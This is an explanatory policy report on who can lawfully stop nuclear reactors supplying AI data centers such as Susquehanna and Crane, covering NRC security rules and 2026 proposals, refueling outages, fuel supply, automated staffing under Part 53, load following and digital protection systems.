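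The isolation also keeps out officials who might want to stop the reactor quickly. A remote off switch for the NRC or the White House would need a path into systems that section 73.54 is meant to protect, and attackers could try to use the same path.

### Who could lawfully enter

Several kinds of officials can enter a plant, but none gains the right to operate the reactor by doing so.

NRC inspectors have the strongest routine right of entry. Section 50.70 of the agency's regulations requires the company to give NRC resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, once they have identified themselves and followed the plant's security and radiation rules. Employees may not warn others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

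Federal, state and local police on official duty are exempt from the search at the gate, so they can bring in their weapons. The guards still check who they are and why they have come. In an emergency, the company must give authorized emergency workers prompt access. The FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal court could send marshals to enforce an injunction.

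Guards have no right to resist officers carrying out a valid warrant or court order. But attackers might disguise themselves as police, so the guards would have good reason to call the officers' headquarters or the NRC before opening the gate. That delay could matter if the officers had only minutes to act. A governor who sent state police to shut a reactor would probably meet more resistance. Federal law gives the NRC control over nuclear safety, so the company would have a serious legal argument for refusing, and its guards would face conflicting orders from the company and the police.

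Other visitors need an escort at all times. They must show government photo identification and sign a register that records their employer, their citizenship and the purpose of the visit. An Amazon executive could tour Susquehanna on these terms but could not enter the control room unescorted.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor. Lyman (2026) reports the results of the first program in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and guards at 27 of those tested (47 percent) had failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman writes that the NRC ended the program that summer under pressure from the industry.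 He directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stricter security.

After the 2001 attacks, the NRC began testing each plant's security every three years instead of every eight. On April 3, 2026, the commissioners voted to end NRC-led exercises by 2028. Companies will run the exercises instead, and the NRC will observe one at each plant in every inspection cycle, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The agency's staff had recommended a smaller change, with two exercises and an option for companies to do more of the planning.

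Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target of each mock attack. He argued that companies know their plants better than the NRC does and could make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC will also stop labeling exercises "effective" or "ineffective," which Groom said would encourage both sides to learn instead of trying to win.

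A company may well design a more realistic attack than an outsider could, but it also has a reason to avoid exposing a weakness that would be expensive to fix. The NRC chooses the target, which gives some protection against an easy test, but less than planning the whole attack does. Without the labels, it will also be harder to calculate a failure rate like Lyman's.

The same vote reduced security inspections from 287 hours a year per plant to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48 percent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new approach uses about half the resources and concentrates on the issues most important to security. Inspectors will check cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. The cut is in addition to the wider reduction in inspections that NRC staff have proposed.

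### The 2026 proposal to change the guard force

On June 23, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed rewriting its security rules under Executive Order 14300. The main changes for guards at existing plants would be these:

| Subject | Rule in July 2026 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten on site | Company sets the number |
| Police and other offsite forces | Company provides armed responders on site | Company may rely on them partly, or entirely with the Commission's prior approval |
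| What the defenses must prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A radiation release above set dose limits |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |

Companies would still have to hold at least one full exercise a year. They could replace the security supervisor who must always be on site with a technological alternative, without asking the NRC first, if they recorded a technical justification. The proposal would allow the pandemic-era relief from working-hour limits for up to 60 days whenever outside conditions forced staff to stay at a plant.

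The cybersecurity rule would change less. The NRC would drop about 19 percent of the security controls in its guidance. It would also end a separate system for reporting cyber incidents, which no company has ever used, and companies would report those incidents through the existing systems for safety and security events.

Lyman objected the same day in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). He said the aim was to save owners money by letting them cut security, and that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely only on local police. In his view, police might arrive late because of other emergencies and would lack the training and equipment to defeat a modern terrorist attack. He also objected that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the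 Three Mile Island accident.

The proposal's text supports much of this, but it sets conditions for relying on police. A company would have to show that its barriers could delay attackers until the police arrived, plan for the police being unavailable, and offer the police regular training. The guards' training and qualification standards would not apply to police officers. The NRC expects the new alternatives to mostly suit other types of reactor, with security built into their design, rather than light-water plants like Susquehanna and Crane.

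The agency's cost estimate also suggests that it does not expect many existing plants to dismiss their guards. The agency estimates the savings from the whole rule at $45 million to $52 million a year, or around half a million dollars for each of the country's 94 reactors. If a guard costs a company $100,000 a year, removing the 32 people needed to fill ten posts would save a single plant more than $3 million a year.

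Lyman's claim about radiation is better supported. The proposed limits would allow a person at the edge of the exclusion area to receive up to 25 rem over two hours. The NRC estimates that nobody at the edge of the Three Mile Island site received more than 0.1 rem in 1979. The agency responds that existing plants would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposed text would also let them base their defenses on the dose limits.

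The NRC does not seem to have answered Lyman directly. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal in general terms, saying it would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security" (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, 2026). The idea of counting on police is older than the executive order. An earlier NRC draft, *The Role of Law Enforcement in the Physical Protection Program*, would have let companies take police help into account instead of planning a complete defense with their own guards.

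Relying on police would also change who controls the armed force. Company guards answer to the owner, who earns money when the reactor runs, while local police answer to public officials, who might be more willing to help enforce a shutdown order against the owner. But a plant without armed responders would have fewer people on site to protect the operators if someone tried to take over the control room.

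The public could comment on the proposal until July 27, 2026. It was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a separate rule, on test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. The NRC does not appear to have adopted the proposal since, so the minimum of ten armed responders probably still applies. Companies would have 180 days to comply after a final rule is published.

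## Refueling outages: the stop that comes by itself

A light-water reactor has to stop every 18 to 24 months so that workers can open it and replace part of its fuel. Nobody has to trip the reactor or order the company to shut it down. But the owner knows the date far in advance and has usually arranged for other plants to supply its customers during the outage.

### Why the fuel runs down

Fresh fuel for a large US reactor is uranium containing up to about 5 percent uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. Fission uses up the uranium-235 and leaves fragments, some of which absorb neutrons. Part of the remaining uranium turns into plutonium, which also splits, but not enough forms to make up for the loss, so reactivity falls month by month.

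To last two years, a core has to start with much more reactivity than it needs. Control rods and neutron-absorbing material in some of the fuel hold the surplus down. In a pressurized-water reactor, boron dissolved in the water also helps. As the fuel wears out, operators withdraw the rods or dilute the boron. In a boiling-water reactor, they can also pump water through the core faster, which sweeps out steam bubbles and leaves more water to slow the neutrons. Eventually they run out of adjustments, and the reactor can no longer hold full power.

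A reactor whose fuel can no longer sustain full power can still run at lower power. Cooler fuel captures fewer neutrons without splitting, and denser water slows neutrons better, so each small drop in power restores some reactivity. Engineers call this gradual decline in power a coastdown.

Susquehanna's Unit 1 went through a coastdown in early 2026. NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the unit at 95 percent power, and NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for March 22, 2026* (2026) lists it at 79 percent, a loss of about 0.4 percentage points a day. Talen shut it down the next day. Had it kept running and declining at that rate, it would have reached half power around the beginning of June. The safety analysis for each fuel load limits how far a coastdown can go, but a reactor cut off from new fuel would lose power over weeks or months instead of stopping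 suddenly.

### What happens during an outage

A refueling outage at a plant like Susquehanna goes roughly like this:

1. Operators lower the power, disconnect the generator and insert the control rods. They bring the reactor to cold shutdown, usually within a day or so, and pumps go on removing the decay heat.
2. Crews unbolt the lid of the reactor vessel, lift it off with a crane and flood the space above the core. The water cools the fuel and shields the workers from its radiation.
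3. Working from a bridge over the water, a crew moves the fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel tubes, one at a time. Industrial Info's *Fall Nuclear Plant Refueling and Maintenance Outage Time is Here* puts the share replaced at about a third. Each Susquehanna core holds 764 assemblies, so that would be about 255. The crew rearranges many of the others to even out the power across the core.
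4. Other crews inspect and repair the turbine, pumps, valves and electrical equipment.
5. The company carries out NRC-required tests that it can't safely do while the reactor is running.
6. Crews close the vessel and check it for leaks. Operators then withdraw the control rods, test how the new core behaves and raise the power over several days.

Tests are a separate reason to stop. *Conditions of licenses* requires water-cooled power reactors to undergo leak testing of the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Crews also simulate a loss of offsite power to see whether the diesel generators start, and examine welds with ultrasound. Technical specifications typically require many of these tests every 24 months and allow a quarter more time, up to 30 months, if needed. A company that missed the deadline could have to treat the untested equipment as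 out of service, which might force a shutdown even if the reactor still had usable fuel.

Replacing the fuel is a fairly small part of the work done during a refueling outage. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Status of U.S. Nuclear Outages*, refueling can take as few as 10 days, although most outages last longer. EIA (2024) reported an average of 38 days in 2023 and 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, when the longest outage, at Sequoyah Unit 2 in Tennessee, lasted 59 days. Power Magazine's *Planning is key to successful nuclear refueling outages* reports that owners have become much faster at completing these outages since the 1990s.

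Refueling outages still often run past their schedules. The 22 outages of fall 2025 averaged 36.4 days against a planned 29.4, according to *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a post on an industry website. Susquehanna's Unit 1 beat its schedule in spring 2026, finishing in 43 days instead of 46 (Core Content, 2026, *Susquehanna 1 completes Spring refueling outage in 43 days*). The unit was back at 47 percent power on May 5, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for May 05, 2026* (2026).

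A 30-day outage every 24 months keeps a reactor offline 4.1 percent of the time (30 of 730 days). A 43-day outage raises that to 5.9 percent. Talen refuels one of Susquehanna's two units each spring, so the plant runs on a single reactor for about six weeks a year, or 12 percent of the time.

### The people an outage needs

A senior operator must supervise fuel movements and have no other duties while doing so. This person's license may cover only fuel handling. A senior operator must also be at the plant throughout refueling and during the startup and approach to power.

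The supervisor's post must be staffed 168 hours a week, so three people working the maximum of 72 hours could cover it. Any senior operator licensed for the unit can do the job, so the work would stop only if nearly all of them refused. But a refusal would be more effective during an outage than during normal operation, because the reactor is already off and the operators wouldn't have to shut it down.

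Most of the labor for a refueling outage comes from outside the plant. A US plant typically brings in about a thousand temporary workers, sometimes many more, including pipefitters, electricians, crane crews and radiation technicians. Many travel from plant to plant during the spring and fall outage seasons. Core Content counted 34 refueling outages scheduled for spring 2026, so companies were competing for some of the same crews.

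No NRC rule sets the number of contractors for a refueling outage. A company that couldn't get enough of them could postpone optional repairs and concentrate on refueling and the required tests. A contractors' strike would therefore probably lengthen an outage. It would keep the reactor off for good only if the company could find nobody else with the specialized skills to open and close the reactor vessel.

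### Susquehanna with one reactor off

With one unit off, the other would fall 673 megawatts short of Amazon's full 1,920-megawatt contract. This assumes each unit produces 1,247 megawatts, which is half of the plant's total and matches the rating for Unit 2 in GridInfo's *TalenEnergy Susquehanna*, a compilation of power plant data.

The gap may be larger, because Talen owns only 90 percent of the plant, according to Talen Energy's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*. An electric cooperative owns the rest. Unless Talen buys the cooperative's share of the output, it has about 1,122 megawatts to sell from one unit.

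The contract also grows in stages. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* gives ranges of 840 to 1,200 megawatts by 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 by 2032, depending on how fast Amazon builds. The table shows what each amount would mean during an outage, with the other unit at full power.

| Amazon contract | All of one unit (1,247 MW) | Talen's share of one unit (1,122 MW) |
|---|---|---|
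| 840 MW, low end for 2029 | 407 MW to spare | 282 MW to spare |
| 1,200 MW, high end for 2029 | 47 MW to spare | 78 MW short |
| 1,680 MW, low end for 2032 | 433 MW short | 558 MW short |
| 1,920 MW, full contract | 673 MW short | 798 MW short |

The running unit may also be below full power. On April 30, 2026, with Unit 1 still off, Talen had reduced Unit 2 to 90 percent for maintenance, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report for April 30, 2026* (2026). That one reactor was producing about 1,120 megawatts, more than enough for the existing direct line to Amazon's campus, which carries at most 300.

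If Amazon took the full contract amount, a shortfall of 673 megawatts for 43 days would total about 695,000 megawatt-hours. Amazon would use about 16.8 million megawatt-hours over a year at that rate, and Talen Energy reports producing approximately 17 million at Susquehanna in 2025. Talen's nuclear output could therefore roughly match Amazon's use over a year, but not in every hour.

Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, told investors that the company's other plants could back up a unit during an outage, Power Magazine reported, although only the reactors could supply the carbon-free power that the contract is meant to provide. Talen's 1,049-megawatt Freedom gas plant in Pennsylvania could fill the gap alone. If it did, Amazon's computers would keep running during the outage but would cause more carbon emissions.

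Talen Energy still has good reason to finish on time. It has promised Amazon certain amounts of power and standards of reliability, and Amazon may be entitled to compensation if Talen falls short. In 2025, Talen extended a Unit 2 outage by about three weeks for $20 million of extra maintenance, expecting to regain at least 27 megawatts of output, according to MarketBeat's (2025) automated summary of its earnings call. The longer outage helped push a measure of Talen's free cash flow to minus $78 million in the second quarter, according to Fintool (2025). Talen apparently judged the extra power worth the lost sales.

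Crane has only one reactor, so the plant will produce no power during refueling outages. Microsoft's data centers will keep drawing power from the grid, as they would after a reactor trip. Constellation can refuel the 11 reactors in Google's deal at different times.

### Turning a planned stop into a lasting one

An ordinary refueling outage gives people very little control over a data center. The owner schedules it, usually for spring or fall when electricity demand is low, and it ends when the work is done. An official who wanted to stop a reactor at a random point in a 24-month cycle would wait a year on average for the next outage. At Susquehanna, the two units' outages don't overlap, so refueling alone would never stop the whole plant.

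The outage is more useful as a chance to keep a reactor off. Three of the reactors that the NRC kept shut were already off for refueling when it acted: Three Mile Island Unit 1 in 1979, Peach Bottom Unit 2 in 1987 and one of the two at San Onofre in 2012. The agency only had to prevent them from restarting. A company doesn't normally need the NRC's consent to restart after refueling, so the agency would have to issue an order or get the company to agree to wait.

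Withholding new fuel would also turn a planned outage into a lasting shutdown, but it would take months or longer. NukeWorker's *Susquehanna 1* estimated that Unit 1 had 79 percent of its fuel left 157 days after its May 2026 restart. If Talen received no more fuel from December 2026, Unit 2 would probably run down in spring 2027, unless its next load had already arrived. Unit 1 could run until about spring 2028.

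### Where the fuel comes from

Talen Energy buys its fuel through separate contracts for raw uranium, conversion, enrichment and fabrication. Mills extract uranium oxide from ore. A conversion plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. Centrifuges then raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to as much as 5 percent, and a fabricator turns the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies designed for a particular type of reactor.

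All this usually takes a year and a half to two years, and companies sign most of the contracts well before that. They typically decide the number and enrichment of the new assemblies nine to 12 months before an outage. The enriched uranium has to reach the fabricator several months ahead, and the finished fuel usually arrives at the plant one to three months before the shutdown. Once the fuel has arrived, a supplier can no longer stop the refueling by refusing to deliver it.

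Nuclear fuel comes from few suppliers. The United States has one commercial conversion plant (in Illinois), one large commercial enrichment plant (in New Mexico), and three companies that make fuel for its large reactors. Switching fuel makers takes years because engineers have to show that the new fuel will behave safely alongside the old. A government that wanted to cut off fuel would have only a few factories and border crossings to control, but it would need legal grounds to make suppliers break their contracts. It would also have trouble singling out one data center's reactor without an order aimed at that plant.

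Susquehanna has contracts for all the fuel it needs through the 2028 load, more than half for 2029 and over 20 percent for 2030. Talen has no current exposure to Russian suppliers. It still warns investors that limited supplies of some components could cause unplanned outages.

Congress has already restricted nuclear fuel for political reasons. In 2024 it banned imports of enriched uranium from Russia, which supplied about a quarter of what US reactors used. But the law allowed waivers until the end of 2027 to give plants time to find other suppliers. Congress wanted to hurt Russia's nuclear industry without stopping American reactors. A fuel cutoff meant to stop those reactors would meet much more resistance from owners and grid operators.

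### Reactors that rarely or never stop for fuel

Some reactors can refuel while running. In Canada's CANDU reactors, one machine pushes new fuel bundles into one end of a horizontal channel while another collects old ones at the other end. A unit at the Darlington plant in Ontario ran without stopping for 1,106 days, until February 2021. CANDU reactors still need maintenance outages, but their owners have more freedom to choose when. X-energy, a US company backed by Amazon, is developing a reactor that would continuously take in fuel pebbles about the size of billiard balls.

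Part 53, the NRC's new licensing route, requires a licensed supervisor with no other duties to oversee changes to the core, except when the reactor is refueled while producing power (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*, 2026).

However, a fuel cutoff could work faster on reactors that refuel while running. They don't need two years' worth of surplus reactivity, so they usually carry much less. A CANDU reactor that stopped receiving new bundles would begin to lose power within weeks. The time the plant could keep running would depend mainly on its stock of fresh fuel, and an owner worried about a cutoff could store more.

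Other designs would go years between refuelings. Westinghouse expects its eVinci microreactor to run for at least eight years on one load, and Oklo, another US developer, is aiming for ten years or more. Once such a reactor started, withholding fuel would have no effect for most of a decade. People would have more control before the first load, because many of these designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which very few plants can make. Required inspections and tests could still force a stop sooner, unless the NRC let the company do them with the reactor running or postpone them until the next refueling.

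## How automation and new rules reduce the human part

Susquehanna and Crane must still have as many licensed operators on shift as the NRC's 1983 rule required. The reductions in human involvement mainly affect unbuilt reactors. Under Part 53, which took effect in April 2026, a company proposes its own crew size, and at some plants the people at the controls will not need individual NRC licenses.

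### Plants that need people in an accident, and plants that don't

Part 53 is the first new framework for approving US reactors since 1989, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026). Developers can use it or the older routes, Parts 50 and 52. Existing plants remain under Part 50.

The NRC puts each Part 53 plant into one of two classes, defined in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*. People may have to act to limit the consequences of an accident at an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, but not at a "self-reliant-mitigation" plant. To qualify as self-reliant, a design must meet five criteria, which roughly require that the reactor stay within the NRC's radiation limits in the accidents its designers analyze even if nobody acts, and that no plausible human mistake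 can disable its safety features.

Whether a reactor can qualify depends largely on its decay heat. Today's large plants mostly rely on pumps to remove it. A reactor supplying 5 megawatts of electricity makes only about 1 megawatt of decay heat just after a trip, and in a suitable design that heat can escape through the vessel wall to the surrounding air. Some new designs also use fuel grains coated in ceramic layers that hold in radioactive material at temperatures up to around 1,600°C.

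The classes concern accidents, not everyday operation. A self-reliant plant must still have enough staff to monitor its reactors continually.

### A license that comes with the job

Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve manipulating the controls receives a license automatically, without applying to the NRC. The company trains and examines these operators under programs that the NRC approves along with the plant's own license.

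| | Susquehanna and Crane | Part 53, interaction-dependent | Part 53, self-reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's license | Individual NRC license | Individual NRC license | General license that comes with the job |
| Crew size | Fixed table | Plan approved for the plant | Plan approved for the plant |
| Senior operators | One in the control room while a reactor runs | Must supervise the operators; the plan sets the number | None; generally licensed operators direct one another |
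| Human shutdown | Manual trip in the control room | Immediate, from the operators' location | Immediate, from the operators' location |

The rule sets no minimum number of people for a self-reliant plant. Keeping one person on watch 168 hours a week takes four people if each works an average of no more than 54 hours (168 / 54 = 3.1, rounded up). Susquehanna needs at least 16 people for its two reactors. If the NRC allowed one person to monitor ten small reactors, four people could staff all ten.

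These operators would have less bargaining power than Susquehanna's. In a strike, Talen can staff the controls only with people who already hold licenses for Susquehanna. The owner of a self-reliant plant could train other employees and have them operate the reactor without waiting for the NRC to license them. The general license can also cover several plants if the operator works at all of them.

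The NRC can suspend an individual operator's general license, for instance for breaking its rules or for conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation. It can therefore still remove a particular person from the controls, but it no longer decides in advance who may use them.

### Staffing plans and remote operation

The NRC wrote its fixed staffing table for large light-water reactors. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), which covers Part 53 plants with individually licensed operators, explains that the table could require too many or too few people at other designs. Under Part 53, a company instead proposes how many operators it needs in each mode of operation, from full power to refueling, and must support those numbers with studies of the operators' tasks and workload. Its staffing plan must also cover maintenance, firefighting, radiation protection and security.

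Once the NRC approves the staffing plan, the company must maintain that staffing until it has certified that the reactor has permanently closed and the fuel has been removed, according to the eCFR's text of section 53.740. Buying better software would not by itself allow the company to cut operators below the approved level.

The NRC had accepted smaller crews before Part 53. In 2021, it approved a plan by NuScale, a US developer of small light-water reactors, to run up to 12 reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. NuScale also dropped the separate engineering adviser that the NRC had introduced after Three Mile Island. NRC staff based the approval partly on a test of the crew in a control room and partly on the fact that the plant needs less operator action.

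The 2026 guidance goes further and describes remote operation. A staffing plan may include portable devices that let staff monitor a plant from outside the control room or off the site. If a company wants to run several sites from one control room, its plan should explain how. Engineers who advise the crew may also be elsewhere, and reviewers then look at how quickly they answer a call. The NRC would still have to approve each arrangement.

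The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires both classes of plant to let licensed operators begin a shutdown immediately "from their location." It does not require that location to be at the plant.

A remote shutdown button depends on a communications link, and designers have to decide what happens if the link fails. If the reactor shuts down automatically, anyone who cuts the link can stop it. If it keeps running, an attacker who cuts the link can keep operators from stopping it remotely, and someone at the plant would have to shut it down. A remote control center also needs to send commands into the plant, but existing plants have one-way data devices meant to block incoming commands.

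### Load following without a person's consent

Load following means changing a plant's output to match demand. In Part 53, the term covers only automatic changes in response to instructions or signals from outside the plant. These could come from a grid operator or, at a plant built for one customer, from the data center's own software.

Paragraph (f) of section 53.740 allows load following if at least one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand. The safeguard must be able to refuse when the demand could threaten safe operation or when the condition of the plant's equipment rules it out. Suppose a data center asks a 100-megawatt reactor to go from 60 megawatts to full power in one minute, but the reactor can safely rise by only 5 megawatts a minute. Any of these could provide the refusal:

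- An automatic protection system could trip the reactor when a reading reached its limit. The limit must be stricter than the one that the plant's safety case relies on. If the safety case assumes a trip at 110 percent power, for example, the limit for load following might be 105 percent.
- An automated control system could reject the demand. It might then raise the power at the safe rate, taking eight minutes instead of one.
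- A licensed operator could refuse.

Because one safeguard is enough, a company can rely on automation alone. At Susquehanna and Crane, a worker who uses equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls. The corresponding Part 53 rule, paragraph (e), requires only that a licensed person be monitoring the plant, and paragraph (f) lifts that requirement during load following.

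The plant must still follow its staffing plan, only licensed people may manipulate the controls by hand, and those people must be able to shut the reactor down immediately. But software that schedules a data center's work could raise and lower the reactor's power all day without anyone approving the changes.

All three safeguards protect the plant. A control system would block a power demand that would overheat the fuel, but it would not block a demand the reactor could safely meet, even if the data center were running a dangerous AI system.

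### The microreactor proposal

On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed another licensing route, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with similar risks. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) describes designs that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, some of which would arrive in one or more shipping containers. The agency hopes to issue operating licenses within six to 12 months of accepting an application. It estimates that the rule would save industry and the NRC between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how future savings are discounted.

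Part 57 would have its own chapter on operator licensing and human factors, based partly on the NRC's approach to research reactors and similar facilities. A research reactor can usually run with one licensed operator at the controls and a senior operator on call. If Part 57 applied the same staffing model, crews would be much smaller than at a large plant.

Remote and autonomous operation matter more for microreactors than for large reactors, because companies want to put microreactors in places where a full crew would be hard to hire. In 2020, NRC staff listed both among the policy questions microreactors would raise. Remote operation means people supervise the reactor from elsewhere, while in autonomous operation the plant's own systems handle routine decisions and people may only watch or respond to alarms. A company could combine the two, with staff at one center monitoring many reactors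 that mostly run themselves.

The proposal would match security requirements to the harm a particular reactor could cause. Companies would likewise base their cybersecurity plans on the consequences of an attack. They could also use alternative rules on drug testing and fitness for duty.

Comments on the proposed Part 57 closed on June 15, and Executive Order 14300 required a final rule by November 23. The NRC still described Part 57 as a proposal in October and does not appear to have adopted it by early December. Microreactor developers can already apply under Part 53.

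### The September 2026 proposal for existing plants

A different proposal could affect the operators at Susquehanna and Crane. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its reactor regulations that would, among other things, "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff." The changes would apply to both existing and new plants. An earlier NRC presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), identifies the proposal as a revision of Part 55, the regulations on operators' licenses.

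Part 55 covers examinations, medical checks, experience and requalification. The fixed staffing table is in Part 50, and the summary of the proposal reported by gHale lists no change to that table. At existing plants, the proposal would therefore probably make it easier to become or remain an operator without reducing the number on shift. That could still weaken the operators' position by making them easier to replace. It could also help a plant like Palisades, where most of a recent class failed the initial examination.

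The proposal would also revise the rules for reporting events that are not emergencies, such as an ordinary unplanned trip.

The White House's regulatory review office received the proposal on July 17 and still had it on September 1, according to a tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors. PolicyRisk's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks*, a page that summarizes federal rules, lists November 9 as the comment deadline. The NRC must consider those comments before adopting the changes, so the current licensing rules probably still apply.

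### Reactors outside the NRC's authority

Some reactors do not need an NRC license, so the NRC cannot order them to stop. Federal law allows the Energy Department to authorize many reactors built for its own purposes, and the military can authorize reactors for military use.

These exemptions could become important for AI. On the day he signed Executive Order 14300, President Trump also ordered the Energy Department to use its authority to get privately funded reactors built on its land to power AI data centers. He also ordered it to designate data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. A company could then have a data center and a reactor on federal land without NRC oversight. However, a 1974 law requires an NRC license for some demonstration reactors that supply a utility's grid or test a design for commercial use.

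Several people could still stop a reactor that the Energy Department had authorized:

- The operators on shift could shut it down, and the company that employs them could order them to.
- The department's officials could withdraw their authorization or order the company to stop. The energy secretary could do the same, and the president could direct the secretary to act.
- Congress could forbid the operation by law or, if the reactor depended on federal money, cut off its funds.

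At a military reactor, the order to shut down could come from the officers responsible for it, the secretary of the service, or the president. The Army set up its own microreactor program in 2025, with reactors that private companies would own and run. Who can give the order depends on the reactor's legal authorization rather than its location, because a reactor on a military base can also have an NRC license, as the Air Force planned for Eielson base in Alaska.

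The Energy Department could order a shutdown faster than the NRC could, because the official giving the order might also control the site and the contract. But the department is responsible for promoting nuclear power and AI as well as for the reactor's safety, so its officials might be reluctant to stop a project they had recruited.

The NRC regains its authority when a company builds one of these designs as an ordinary commercial plant. Its rule on test data, finalized on October 22, 2026, lets applicants rely on safety evidence from the Energy Department or the military (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC should concentrate on new risks instead of reexamining old ones. The rule still requires applicants to show how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC requirements and to account for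 changes to the design or site. Once the NRC issues a license, it can order the plant to shut down like any other.

### New reactors for data centers

The technology companies' contracts for new designs cover plants that do not exist yet. The dates below are the earliest the companies announced for delivering power.

| Customer and developer | Plan | Earliest power |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and X-energy | Four 80-megawatt reactors near Richland, Washington, with room for eight more | 2030s |
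| Google and Kairos Power | A 50-megawatt plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the first of several totaling 500 megawatts by 2035 | 2030 |
| Meta and Oklo | A 1,200-megawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio | 2030 |
| Meta and TerraPower | Two reactors totaling up to 690 megawatts, with rights to power from six more | 2032 |

Kairos is the furthest along of the projects in the table. The NRC approved construction of its demonstration reactor at Oak Ridge in 2023 and of the electricity-producing plant there in 2024. In December 2025, the NRC finished its safety review for a construction permit for TerraPower's first reactor, in Wyoming. Meta's two units would come later. Oklo chose Energy Department authorization for its first plant, in Idaho. The Amazon plant in Washington and the Meta campus in Ohio were still at an early stage when the companies announced them.

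Part 53 may not apply to the first of these plants. Kairos and TerraPower applied for their construction permits under Part 50, so they would need exemptions to use smaller crews than the fixed table requires. Later plants could choose Part 53.

New designs could also connect a reactor more closely to a data center. Google's first plant will feed the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid, so a trip there would not by itself stop Google's computers. But a reactor that cools itself without pumps has less need for offsite power, and that need is one of the main reasons a large reactor cannot run disconnected from the grid. With automatic load following, a group of small reactors might supply a campus that had no grid connection. Stopping those reactors would cut off the campus's main source of power.

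Batteries or some other storage would still have to handle sudden changes. X-energy says its reactor can go from full power to 40 percent in 12 minutes, which is 4 megawatts a minute for an 80-megawatt unit. AI chips can change their demand by much more than that in a second. TerraPower's design stores heat in tanks of molten salt, which can raise the plant's output from 345 to 500 megawatts for about five and a half hours, using roughly 850 megawatt-hours of stored energy. If the reactor tripped with the tanks full and the turbine still working, the salt could supply 345 megawatts for about two and a half hours, so an operator could stop the reactor in seconds without immediately stopping the electricity.

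### Digital protection systems

Owners of existing plants are replacing electronics from the 1960s and 1970s with digital equipment. Oconee in South Carolina was the first US plant to install a fully digital reactor protection system, beginning in 2011. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, had digital protection from the start.

A typical digital protection system has four separate channels. Each measures quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron levels and compares them with fixed limits. If at least two channels detect a reading outside its limit, the system trips the reactor. The software follows fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. It does not learn from data or determine how much power a customer should have.

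The main new danger is a software error that disables all four channels at once. Engineers guard against such common-cause failures by testing the software and adding a backup that works differently. NRC policy also calls for independent displays and manual controls in the main control room, so operators can start critical safety functions themselves if the automatic system fails, as it did at Salem in 1983.

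In November 2026, the NRC proposed revising the guidance companies use to decide whether a digital upgrade needs the agency's approval in advance. The draft would remove wording that companies had understood to exclude reactor protection systems and the systems that start emergency cooling, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Companies would still have to evaluate each change. The revision could bring digital protection to more existing plants, but it would not change how many operators they need.

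### AI tools at existing plants

AI tools at US plants mostly help staff find information, plan work and predict faults. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California announced in 2024 that it was installing a generative AI tool to search the plant's technical documents. At Salem, PSEG has worked with Idaho National Laboratory on software to predict faults in the pumps that bring in cooling water. Constellation has used machine learning to predict how the cores of its boiling-water reactors will behave, which helps engineers choose how much new fuel to load.

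The nuclear industry is also starting to use AI for the paperwork behind plant safety. The American Nuclear Society's *What's reshaping nuclear licensing and compliance today?* (2026) describes its use in writing documents, evaluating engineering changes and keeping plant records consistent with the equipment. The article argues that these tools will not replace technical expertise. They could still affect the reactor indirectly. If an AI tool made a mistake in the calculation behind a trip limit and the engineer checking it missed the error, the operators would be relying on a wrong number.

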